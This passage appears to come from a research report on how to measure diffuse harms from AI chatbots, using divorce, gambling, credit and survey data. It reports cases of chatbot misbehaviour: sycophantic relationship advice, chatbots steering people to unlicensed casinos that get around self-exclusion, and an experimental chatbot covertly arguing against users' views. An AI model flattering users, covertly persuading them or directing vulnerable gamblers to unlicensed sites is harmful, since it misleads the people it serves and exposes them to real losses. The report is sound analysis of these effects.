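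Both results could mean that Facebook harms marriages, perhaps by making it easier to find a former partner, but they fit equally well with unhappy spouses spending more time on Facebook. Valenzuela and colleagues acknowledged that either explanation would fit. The state figures also cannot show whether the people who divorced were the ones who used Facebook. The period included a financial crisis that hit some states much harder than others, and statistical adjustments seldom remove such an effect completely.

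The delay between marital trouble and divorce is another reason for doubt. Many of the couples who divorced in 2009 must have been in trouble before Facebook was common in their state. A link that appears so quickly seems more likely to come from unhappy people joining Facebook, although Facebook could have led some couples already in trouble to divorce.

Others described the result less cautiously. Boston University wrote in *Published study finds social media souring marriages* that more Facebook users "would increase" divorce rates, then warned in the next sentence against reading the finding as causal.

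A similar study of chatbots would have the same problems. For example, if graduates use chatbots more and divorce less, states with many graduates could have more chatbot use and fewer divorces even if chatbots do nothing to prevent divorce.

Lawyers' impressions were even less reliable. Bustle's *Facebook use can predict divorce so you might want to log off* repeats a claim that one in five American divorce cases in 2009 named Facebook. It also cites a 2010 report in which 81 percent of top divorce lawyers had seen more evidence from social networks over five years. But Facebook can appear in a case just because an affair left messages there that would once have been sent as letters. The 81 percent is a share of lawyers, not of divorces, so it doesn't measure how many marriages ended because of Facebook.

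### Measures that could move sooner

Several other measures could pick up strain before anyone files for divorce. The timings here are rough guesses:

| Measure | When it might move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time-use diaries | Within weeks | High, since people must account for a whole day |
| Surveys of relationship satisfaction | Within weeks or months | High to start, low to add a question |
| Bookings for couples counselling | After several months | Low, if providers share their counts |
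| Divorce applications | After a year or more | Almost nothing |

**Time-use diaries** record what people did on a particular day and, in some surveys, who was with them. The American Time Use Survey has collected both since 2003. A fall in the hours that couples spend together could be an early sign of strain, but it could also result from changes in work schedules, such as more people working nights. Most people in that survey complete only one diary, so it can show changes across the population but not within a particular couple.

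**Counselling bookings** are easy to count, but many counsellors work privately and no one collects all their figures. Forshaw cites a report that people are increasingly turning to couples therapy, but gives no numbers. Bookings could also drop while relationships get worse, because couples who would have paid a counsellor may now use a chatbot for free.

**Panel surveys**, which question the same people repeatedly, are the most promising. Britain's Understanding Society has interviewed members of thousands of households every year since 2009, and in some years it asks people with partners how often they quarrel or consider separating. Running such a panel costs millions of pounds a year, but adding a question costs comparatively little. The results usually take a year or more to reach researchers, so a smaller panel with monthly online questions would give earlier warning.

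Thoughts of separation are also much more common than divorces, which makes a change easier to detect. Suppose that a panel includes 10,000 people with partners, that 5 percent of them often discuss their relationship with a chatbot, and that doing so raises their risk of both divorce and thoughts of separation by 30 percent. Of those 500 people, about four would divorce in an ordinary year, and chatbot use would add about one, too few to distinguish from chance. If 10 percent of people ordinarily consider separating in a given year, the expected number among the 500 is 50, and chatbot use would add 15, or slightly more than two standard deviations.

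An established panel also has answers from before ChatGPT existed, so researchers could check whether people who now discuss their quarrels with a chatbot were already unhappier in 2021. Researchers should add a question about how often someone discusses the relationship with a chatbot and ask both partners separately, because a partner who never uses one may be affected too. Panels also need to keep following people after they separate, since those who move out are easy to lose track of.

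### What is known about chatbots and couples

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked whether people who take their relationship problems to chatbots are more likely to separate. The existing evidence is about what chatbots reply and how people feel about those replies.

*Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026), a news report, cites a Stanford study of 11 leading language models, whose responses to interpersonal dilemmas were nearly 50 percent more sycophantic than those of humans. The comparison with humans is useful because someone without a chatbot might well ask a friend who also hears only one side. If close friends are more flattering than the people in the study, the practical difference is smaller.

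The same report quotes a therapist who has seen a sharp increase within six months in clients who mention AI when discussing their relationships. Other therapists warn that quoting a chatbot in an argument can leave a partner feeling outnumbered. These accounts suggest how harm could happen, but therapists mostly meet couples already in difficulty, and more clients would mention AI as its use grew even if it did no damage.

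In interviews for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), some young American adults worried that a chatbot would confidently judge a conflict from one person's account. One did not want it to make the other person in the conflict seem like a villain, and another preferred several interpretations to choose from.

Another concern is that AI companions might compete with human partners. Interviews suggest that AI companionship can both affect human relationships and be affected by them. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) describes a woman who first asked a chatbot for workout advice, then talked to it about her unhappy marriage, and eventually formed a romantic bond with it. Because her marriage was already in trouble, a later divorce would be poor evidence that the chatbot had done harm. Another participant ended her AI relationship after she started a human one.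 Some of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) drifted away from their companions as their social lives improved, while others left because the AI relationship took too much of their time. Small groups of volunteers like these cannot show which pattern is most common.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can also help couples. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples used a chatbot together, and it prompted both partners to talk about themselves. Participants often described it as a neutral third party that could calm a disagreement, though they did not see it as a replacement for a counsellor. Because both partners were present, the chatbot did not have to rely on one person's version of events, so the effect of chatbots on couples may depend on whether people use them alone or together. A survey could easily ask about this.

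*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested an app whose chatbot asks users about their breakup, identifies a belief that is holding them back and helps them imagine alternatives. A single session led to a lasting reduction in distress. The control group only answered questionnaires, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot helped more than talking to a friend or writing in a diary would have. Divorce figures would not capture this kind of benefit, because it comes after the relationship has ended.

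### When a divorce is the better outcome

A rise in divorce filings would not by itself be evidence of harm, since a chatbot might help someone leave a violent or miserable marriage. Court data on domestic violence orders offer a partial check, because applications for these orders might rise along with divorce filings if chatbots were helping people leave violent partners. More violence could also raise both, so an analyst would need surveys of how many people experience it. In England and Wales, people applied for a record 36,376 domestic violence remedy orders in 2025, 5 percent more than in 2024, and most of these were orders against violence or harassment.

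A fall in divorces is just as ambiguous, because a chatbot might help repair one marriage and persuade someone else to stay with a dangerous partner. Researchers could use household panels to help tell these outcomes apart, by asking both people who separated and those who stayed about their safety, finances and wellbeing a year or two later.

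## Gambling, bank and credit records

Money troubles usually appear in a bank's records long before they reach a court. Suppose a man starts betting more than he can afford. His bank records each deposit with the bookmaker on the day he makes it. Over the next few weeks his savings run down and he goes into overdraft, spending more than his account holds. Then he misses a payment on a credit card or a car loan, and the lender reports it to a credit bureau, a company that keeps files on how people repay their debts. If he keeps missing payments, the lender may hand the debt to a collection agency. Bankruptcy usually comes last, if it comes at all, because most people try everything else first.

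Not everyone goes through these steps in order. Someone with large savings can lose them all without missing a payment, while someone with no savings may miss a payment in the first month. Most early signs also have innocent explanations, such as the expense of replacing a broken boiler. Gambling deposits are unusual because they are both early and specific, so gambling is a good case for testing how soon financial records can reveal a diffuse harm.

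### Gambling in a British bank's records

*The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021) uses anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, the UK's largest retail bank. The records cover up to 6.5 million customers, about a tenth of the population, for up to seven years. The study compares 31 outcomes, from missed mortgage payments to spending on hobbies, with the share of their money that customers gambled.

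Heavy gamblers are hard to study with surveys because there are few of them and they may hide or misremember what they spend. A 2010 British survey of 7,756 people based its estimate of disordered gambling on fewer than 100 cases. The bank's records don't depend on memory. In a random sample of about 102,000 customers, 43 percent gambled electronically at least once in 2018. The median gambler spent £125 that year but the mean was £1,345, so a small group accounted for much of the money.

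Customers who gambled an extra 10 percent of their spending were about 50 percent more likely to have a payday loan (a small, expensive, short-term loan) the following month. The share with such a loan rose from 0.97 to 1.47 percent. These customers were also about twice as likely to miss a mortgage payment, and they spent less on social activities.

The heaviest gamblers were more likely to die within five years. Among 44-year-old women, the death rate over that period was 69 per 10,000 for those who put 30 percent of their spending into gambling, about 37 percent higher than the 50 per 10,000 for those who did not gamble. The increase was similar for men and at other ages.

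Some customers became heavy gamblers quickly. Muggleton and colleagues looked at 2,168 people whose gambling made up more than 10 percent of their spending in the second quarter of 2015. About half had already gambled heavily three years earlier, but 6.9 percent, or about 150 people, had not gambled at all six months earlier. A yearly survey might find such a person not gambling at one interview and gambling heavily at the next.

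All of these results are associations. Gambling may cause debt, but people in debt may also gamble to try to win their way out, and losing a job or becoming depressed could lead to both. The researchers measured financial outcomes a month after the gambling, which helps show which came first but is not conclusive, because gambling and hardship can both go on for years. Someone who gambled in March and missed a payment in April may have been in debt since January. Adjusting for age, gender and income cannot rule out these other explanations either. The bank also had no information on causes of death.

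### Legal sports betting as a test

In May 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that had banned sports betting in most of the country. Since then, 39 states and the District of Columbia have legalised it on different dates. Because researchers know when access changed, they can use difference-in-differences to compare states that legalised betting with states that had not yet done so.

*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, combined spending data from more than 80 million accounts with a 5 percent sample of American credit reports. Legalising mobile betting increased the share of people who deposited money with an online bookmaker in a given quarter by only 3.1 percentage points, but the share of people with a debt at least 90 days overdue rose by 0.31 points, from a base of 10.71 percent.

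The effect of legal mobile betting on overdue debt would have been impossible to pick out without a comparison group. Between early 2018 and early 2025, the share with overdue debts rose by 1.88 points in states that legalised mobile betting, from 11.13 to 13.01 percent. But it also rose by 1.54 points in states that did not, from 12.17 to 13.71 percent. The difference between the two increases is 0.34 points, close to the 0.31 that Goss and Mangrum estimated with a more careful method. Attributing the whole rise in the betting states to betting would have overstated its effect about sixfold.

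The increase was mainly among younger borrowers, who are also more likely to bet. Among people under 40 with a credit card, the share at least 90 days late rose by 1.02 percentage points from 12.85 percent, a relative increase of 7.9 percent. For car loans, it rose by 0.55 percentage points from 9.80 percent, a relative increase of 5.6 percent, though this estimate is less certain. People over 65 showed no clear change.

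The dilution formula can be used to estimate the effect on bettors themselves. If all the extra overdue debt belonged to the 3.1 percent who took up betting, their rate rose by 0.31/0.031, or 10 percentage points, which nearly doubles the base rate. Goss and Mangrum warn that this is a back-of-the-envelope figure. One problem is that the 3.1 percent includes only people who bet in a particular quarter, while surveys they cite found that 10 to 15 percent of adults had bet online within a year. If the harm were spread over 10 percent of adults, their rate would have risen by about 3 points.

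Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio studied the same change in the law using credit files on about 7 million consumers. In the published version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, legal betting of any kind lowered average credit scores by 0.7 points, on a scale from 300 to 850. Introducing online betting where in-person betting was already legal lowered them by about 12 points. Bankruptcy filings, debts in collection, and overdue credit card and car loan debts all increased.

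These results point in the same direction as the New York study, but the 12-point fall is much larger than the fall of about 1 point that Goss and Mangrum found. It is also much larger than in an earlier draft, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in which online betting lowered scores by an average of about 0.4 percent, or 3 points, and overdue card debts fell instead of rising. The published version isolates the effect of moving from in-person to online betting, which may explain part of the difference. Because the estimate changes so much with the method, it is better evidence that harm exists than of how large the harm is.

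Early results can also point to the wrong kind of debt. Clarida, who published the first study of legal betting and credit, found a small increase in overdue mortgages. Goss and Mangrum, who had several more years of data, found no effect on mortgages.

### How long each record took to change

The two research groups also tracked when each measure began to move:

| Record | Change after legalisation | Source |
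|---|---|---|
| Deposits with online bookmakers | Rose in the first quarter | Goss and Mangrum |
| Credit card limits | Began falling almost at once | Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024 draft |
| Debts at least 90 days overdue | Began rising after about a year | Goss and Mangrum |
| Credit scores | Began falling after about two years | Goss and Mangrum |
| Bankruptcy filings | Rose after about two years, with online betting | Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024 draft |

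Credit files do not include overdrafts, so studying them requires bank data. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) found that after legalisation, financially constrained households overdrew their accounts more often and their card debt grew. Savings may be an even earlier sign, because a household can cut them for years without missing a payment. According to Goss and Mangrum's summary of the same research, each extra dollar spent on betting reduced deposits into investment accounts by nearly a dollar.

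The quick fall in credit card limits is harder to explain. Lenders had seen few extra missed payments at that point, so they may have been reacting to the betting itself or expecting borrowers to have trouble repaying. Or something else may have changed in those states at about the same time.

The studies disagree about bankruptcy. Goss and Mangrum found no increase, but their measure responds slowly to new filings because it counts everyone with a bankruptcy on file, and a bankruptcy can stay on an American credit report for up to ten years. In their 2024 draft, Hollenbeck and colleagues counted new filings and found about 1 extra per 10,000 people each quarter. A year of those would raise the share of people with a bankruptcy on file by only 0.04 percentage points, from a base of 2.99 percent. Goss and Mangrum's standard error was 0.18 points, so they could easily have missed such an increase.

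Credit data can therefore start to show a diffuse financial harm about a year after it begins, but establishing the cause takes longer. Goss and Mangrum published nearly eight years after the court's ruling. They also knew the starting date in each state, which researchers rarely know for chatbots.

### When the comparison group is affected too

Betting apps go by the phone's location, so people in Kansas City, Missouri, could cross into Kansas to bet while betting was still illegal in their own state. Liberty Street Economics' *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a summary of the New York research, reports that the increase in betting deposits in areas within 15 miles of a legal state was about 15 percent of the increase in legal states.

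Suppose that a researcher used only these neighbouring areas as the comparison group. If the true effect is D, the neighbours get 0.15D, and subtracting their change gives:

measured effect = D − 0.15D = 0.85D

The researcher would recover only 85 percent of the effect. Legalisation increased average deposits by about $46 per person per quarter. The neighbours' increase would be 15 percent of that, or $6.90, so the comparison would show $39.10. If the researcher knew the spillover was 15 percent, they could divide $39.10 by 0.85 to get back to $46.

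The error from ignoring spillovers is smaller in practice because most places without legal betting are far from a border. When Goss and Mangrum ignored spillovers, their estimate of the increase in bettors fell from 3.09 to 2.92 percentage points, or about 6 percent.

Spillovers may matter more for debt than for betting. The share of people with overdue debts rose by 0.18 points in neighbouring areas, which is 58 percent of the 0.31-point rise in legal states. Comparing legal states only with their neighbours would therefore show a rise of just 0.13 points. The 0.18-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero. The spillover was larger for credit cards among people under 40, whose share with overdue card debt rose by 1.25 points near the border and by 1.02 points in legal states. Subtracting the border figure from the legal-state figure would give −0.23 points, which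 would make legal betting appear to reduce overdue card debt among young people.

Goss and Mangrum suggest that states with legal betting spend some of the tax revenue from it on helplines and support that people across the border may not get. The gap between 1.25 and 1.02 is also small enough to be due to chance. Either way, a contaminated comparison group can hide a harm or make it look like a benefit.

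This problem would be worse for chatbots, because almost every possible comparison area already has many users. If a region without one popular chatbot still got half the effect through rival products, comparing other regions with it would miss that half. People who never use a chatbot can also be affected, for instance if they share a bank account with someone who does.

### The pandemic objection

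Many states legalised betting around the time of the pandemic, when household finances were changing for other reasons. Americans' savings rate rose to nearly 25 percent and later fell to 2.5 percent, while the government put $1.8 trillion into household budgets. *New Study Challenges Common Negative Sports Betting Narrative* (Edelstein, 2025) reports economist Michael Mandel's argument that these swings may have distorted the early academic studies.

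Mandel's own analysis, *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2025), compares 2019 with 2024 and so avoids the worst of the disruption. Consumer bankruptcies fell by 40 percent in states that had legalised mobile betting by 2021, compared with 34 percent nationally. Credit scores rose by 1.8 percent in those states, about the same as nationally.

These figures count against a very large harm, but they are too coarse to rule out a small one. A 1-point fall from a typical score of 732 is 0.14 percent, which other differences between states could easily hide. A 12-point fall would be about 1.6 percent and harder to miss, so Mandel's figures are a better argument against the largest estimate than against the New York study. He acknowledges that betting could still harm particular groups.

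The pandemic could explain the academic results only if it affected betting states differently from the others, because difference-in-differences removes changes that both groups share. To check for this, Hollenbeck and colleagues compared 13 state policies on welfare and pandemic support in their 2024 draft. The only significant difference was that betting states paid unemployment benefits for longer, which should have made their residents' finances look better rather than worse.

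Goss and Mangrum left out the second quarter of 2020, when most sport stopped, and states that had legalised before that year. Including them made the estimates somewhat smaller but did not change the pattern. This check is only partly reassuring, since the states in the main analysis all legalised during or after the pandemic. Goss and Mangrum also warn that their results for student loans may be wrong, because the government paused repayments for several years.

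Mandel also points out that gambling made up 1.04 percent of consumer spending in 2024, almost the same as in 2017, and concludes that sports betting has mostly replaced other gambling. But Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* (2026) describes a study of more than 180,000 households which suggests that people bet on sports in addition to buying lottery tickets and visiting casinos. Both findings can be true if people who don't bet on sports gambled less, in which case a flat national total would hide growing losses among bettors.

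### Chatbots that recommend unlicensed casinos

Chatbots could contribute to gambling losses by telling people where to bet. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes tests by the journalism organisation Investigate Europe, which published the results in March 2026 with partners including the Guardian. Over two weeks, reporters questioned seven leading chatbots in ten European countries. They asked, for example, for casinos with generous bonuses or fewer checks on customers.

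In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended sites not licensed in Europe. All seven also named casinos that could let people get around Britain's self-exclusion scheme, which allows problem gamblers to block their own access to licensed sites. Some replies included warnings, and Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help with illicit behaviour and offered lawful alternatives.

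The tests show that chatbots will give such recommendations. They don't show how often ordinary users receive them, because in several of the questions the testers asked for exactly the kind of site that regulators worry about. They also don't show how many people place a bet as a result. Someone determined to find an unlicensed casino might have found one through a search engine anyway.

If chatbots do send people to these sites, the harm will not appear in the records of licensed operators, which may even show an improvement. Suppose a woman losing heavily at a licensed casino moves to an unlicensed one that a chatbot suggested. The licensed casino's records will look the same as if she had recovered and stopped gambling. Unlicensed sites may already have most of the market. Peigné and Portocarrero cite a commercial research firm's estimate that illegal operators took 71 percent of online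 gambling revenue in the EU in 2024.

Her bank might record some of the gambling that the licensed casino misses. A card payment to an unlicensed site could appear as gambling, but it could also go through a payment company with an uninformative name, or she might buy cryptocurrency and bet with that. The British bank study likewise missed gambling paid for in cash or through outside payment companies. Overdrafts and missed payments would still appear no matter where she lost the money, but the records might contain no sign of gambling, let alone of a chatbot.

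### What it would take to link chatbots to losses

None of these bank and credit studies recorded who used a chatbot, and the reporters' tests did not follow any gamblers, so this evidence does not show whether chatbot use has increased or reduced anyone's gambling, debt or fraud losses. Research on stock trading during ChatGPT outages cannot show this either, because it concerns investors as a group.

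Bank records contain one crude measure of exposure, payments for chatbot subscriptions. But most people use free versions, and those who pay are probably better off than average. Payment records also don't show what people ask the chatbot.

A better study would ask volunteers to share their chatbot histories and bank records. Software could count conversations about betting, borrowing and investing, and researchers could check whether overdrafts or missed payments became more common afterwards. They would need bank records from several years before each volunteer started using chatbots heavily, because people already in debt have more reason to ask a chatbot about it. Banks often have these records already, so the study would not have to wait years for them.

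The size of the study would depend greatly on the outcome chosen. Suppose heavy use raises financial risks by 30 percent and researchers know what the rates would otherwise have been. At the American base rate of 10.7 percent for seriously overdue debts, the excess would reach two standard deviations with about 400 heavy users. About 0.3 percent of people file for bankruptcy each year, so reaching the same threshold for that outcome would take about 15,000 heavy users.

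These records could also show benefits. For example, a chatbot that helps someone draw up a budget might reduce overdrafts. Bankruptcy is harder to interpret, because it can free people from debts they can never repay. If chatbots explained this option to people who had been struggling for years, filings could rise even though those people were better off.

Studying fraud would require additional data. When someone willingly sends money to a swindler, the payment looks like any other until the victim complains, and many victims never do. Researchers would need the bank's fraud reports and the victim's conversations from before the payment to see whether a chatbot had recommended the supposed investment or warned against it. They would also need conversations from people who considered a similar payment and decided not to make it, because there is no fraud report when a chatbot prevents a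 loss.

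## Surveys and language as measures of changing beliefs

Researchers studying changes in belief have to survey people or look for traces of influence in how they speak and write, because no office records beliefs the way banks record missed payments and courts record divorces. Transcripts can show a chatbot endorsing a false idea, as happened in a small share of Claude conversations, but they rarely show whether the user still holds the idea a month later.

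The choice of survey questions depends on the suspected harm. Chatbots might leave people with more false beliefs, make their beliefs more alike (whether or not those beliefs are true), or weaken their habit of checking what they read. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own measure.

### Accuracy, variety and checking

To measure accuracy, a survey can mix true and false statements and ask people how far they agree with each, from 1 to 7. The score is the average rating of the true statements minus the average rating of the false ones, so someone who agrees equally with everything scores zero.

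Variety is the spread of answers. If the answers are numbers, their standard deviation measures it. If people choose from a fixed list, a convenient measure is the probability that two people picked at random give different answers:

variety = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of people who chose one of the answers. If the shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent, variety is 0.62. If they become 80, 10 and 10 percent, it falls to 0.34.

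People's estimates can become more accurate while becoming less varied. In this invented example, five people estimate what percentage of their country's adults were born abroad, when the true figure is 20%. They then ask the same chatbot, which gives them all the answer 24%.

| | Estimates | Average error | Standard deviation | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8, 14, 20, 26, 32 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 20 |
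| After | 23, 24, 24, 24, 25 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 24 |

The typical person is now closer to the truth, so an accuracy indicator would improve, but the variety has almost disappeared. The group's average is also less accurate, because the five errors used to cancel out and are now all in the same direction. Shared errors matter wherever individual choices add up, for example if investors who consult the same chatbot make similar trades.

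Less variety in people's answers can also be good, because people who learn the right answer agree with each other. Measuring variety is therefore most useful for questions without a settled answer, such as how a town should spend a windfall.

Evidence that chatbots narrow people's beliefs is still limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes simulations in which a model and its users learned from each other. After 200 rounds the simulated users had converged, often on extreme views, but the simulations simplify how people form beliefs. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested real conversations with six models. The conversations shifted individual views by about 1 point on a 0–10 scale, but the gap between political parties hardly changed.

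The obvious measure of whether people check AI answers is how often they consult a second source. In a consumer survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 89.5 percent of people accepted at least part of the responsibility for checking AI answers, yet 70.1 percent said they checked only sometimes, rarely or never. Observed behavior may be a more reliable measure than self-reports. Aral (2025) found that people who trust generative AI more spend less time evaluating its search results. But checking less is reasonable if the answers have become more reliable, so a good indicator would compare how often people check wrong answers with how often they check right ones.

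People might also lose the skill of checking whether news is real. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real. Discussing an item with a chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 percent on average. When they judged new items alone straight after these discussions, their accuracy was 15.3 percent lower in week 4 than at the start. But their accuracy in tests before the discussions did not change significantly, so tiredness might explain some of the decline. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study had no comparison group to test this explanation.

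### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", far more often than people did. These words soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but a scientist can paste in a word without adopting it, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people's own vocabulary has changed.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. The study's current version covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026, and software removed those that sounded scripted. For each word, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. It plays the same role as the comparison group in difference-in-differences.

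Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent above its synthetic control, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 22 to 63 percent. The share rose about 30 percent in business and education podcasts and did not rise in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. "Delve" later fell to 15 percent below its control in science and technology, possibly because people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing.

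Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23 percent more common on average after 2022, while their synonyms barely changed. The absolute change was small. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, so at 150 words a minute, a listener would hear one or two extra uses in about 111 hours of speech.

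Yakura and colleagues couldn't tell from podcasts whether the speakers used chatbots, so they also ran an experiment. They had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When people then described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern. The test came just three minutes after the game, so the experiment shows that people pick up a chatbot's words but doesn't show whether they keep using them.

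A change in someone's vocabulary is evidence that they have been exposed to chatbot language, but not that their beliefs have changed. A person who says "delve" after a month with ChatGPT may have rejected every opinion it offered, or may have picked up the word from a colleague. Language could help researchers estimate how widely people are exposed to chatbot text, including people who never use a chatbot. But the measure can drift, as Google Flu Trends did, because newer models favour different words and people start avoiding the old ones. Written text is even harder to use because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote it.

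### Experiments on persuasion and knowledge

Experiments can measure beliefs directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, chatbots simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

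In the part of the study with a follow-up, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed participants for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their chatbots were more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters. When 2,782 participants answered again, a median of ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a single conversation changed how people felt about political opponents, but the change did not last.

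Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information, and the results for this use are more reassuring. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults after the 2024 general election and found that about 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information. In trials, another 2,858 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change. Those who used a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount as those who used a search engine. Instructing the chatbot to be sycophantic or persuasive made no clear difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents these trials as evidence that chatbots left people better informed.

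That conclusion is fair for the short term, though the trials can't rule out a small difference between chatbots and search. The estimated difference was 0.02 (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.13), compared with 0.26 for the effect of doing the research at all. The interval extends beyond the ±0.05 range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. They tested participants' beliefs right after the research, so the trials don't show what people remembered later.

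Chatbots can correct even strongly held beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it. In an experiment with 903 people, average belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. Of those who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23 percent ended up leaning against it.

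In a separate experiment, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the chatbot had to persuade people without using facts or reasoning, so evidence seems to account for most of the persuasion. But false evidence may also persuade people. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Whether conversations like these improve a population's beliefs therefore depends largely on how accurate the chatbots are.

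### Why one conversation cannot be multiplied by a billion users

The experiments paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, which seldom happens in ordinary use. Multiplying a shift of 10 points by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would therefore overstate one company's power to swing elections. Political conversations are a small part of chatbot use, and *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of what users asked for in those conversations.

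For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

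The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of this gap. Being in the quiet persuasion group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had changed their views as much as people did after the open conversation, the group's average would have shifted by 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations, about five times the actual shift. A passing mention of a policy in a chat about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation about it.

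Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations is just as misleading, because the effects fade. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each moves them by 10 points, and 40 percent of every shift survives each following month. Multiplication gives an impossible 120 points after a year, but the total would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. The true figure could be higher, since the ten-month results suggest that a small part of the effect lasts much longer. It could also be lower if people stop responding to arguments they have already heard.

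Effects on different people can also cancel out. A chatbot that agrees with everyone could strengthen opinions on both sides. The average would stay the same while opinions moved further apart. This is another reason to measure variety as well as the average.

None of this rules out a slow effect. Velez and colleagues note that even a shift of 1 percentage point could matter in a close election. Their study covered one policy for eight weeks, and participants knew they were taking part in research. The weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect, but diffuse harm might take years to develop.

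### A panel that could detect slow change

To detect slow change, researchers would need to put the same questions to the same people for several years and record their chatbot use. The closest existing model is the field experiment on basic income, in which participants had every conversation logged and answered questions about the policy each week. A longer panel could let people keep their usual chatbots and share their logs voluntarily. It should include factual questions, open questions to measure the variety of answers, and occasional tasks to test whether people check doubtful answers.

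Some survey questions should cover topics on which the main chatbots give different answers. If chatbots shape beliefs, the beliefs of different products' users should diverge on those topics. Suppose that chatbot A usually answers that a four-day working week lowers output, and chatbot B usually answers that it doesn't. Over two years, the share of A's users who think it lowers output rises from 40 to 46 percent, while the share among B's users rises from 42 to 43. The difference-in-differences is 6 − 1, or 5 percentage points.

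But people choose their chatbots, so A's users might have changed their minds more than B's anyway. Researchers could check for this by making the same calculation for topics on which A and B give the same answers. If the result is 1 point, the best estimate of the chatbots' effect falls from 5 points to 4.

Finding suitable topics takes continuous work because models change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact puts neutral questions about disputed claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models and assesses the answers. A panel's researchers could do the same every month and keep the replies as a record of what each chatbot was telling people at the time. The method cannot detect changes that all chatbots cause alike, which may be the larger ones. In *DeliberationBench*, the six models did not differ significantly in how they moved people's views on any of 12 topics.

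The panel would also have to be large. With 2,566 people in its final comparison, the basic income experiment had a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations, so its effect of 0.034 was barely detectable. Halving the error would take about four times as many people, or roughly 10,000. People who are questioned repeatedly may also look up the answers to questions they expect to see again. Comparing the panel with a fresh sample that answers each set of questions only once would show how much this changes the results.

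### Missing baselines and AI-written answers

A panel that starts now cannot show what its members believed before chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) repeats a six-country survey from 2024, when ChatGPT had already been available for more than a year. Older panels can fill part of the gap. The British Election Study, for instance, has surveyed an online panel about politics since 2014. But such a panel helps only with topics it already covered, and older surveys seldom measured how people check information.

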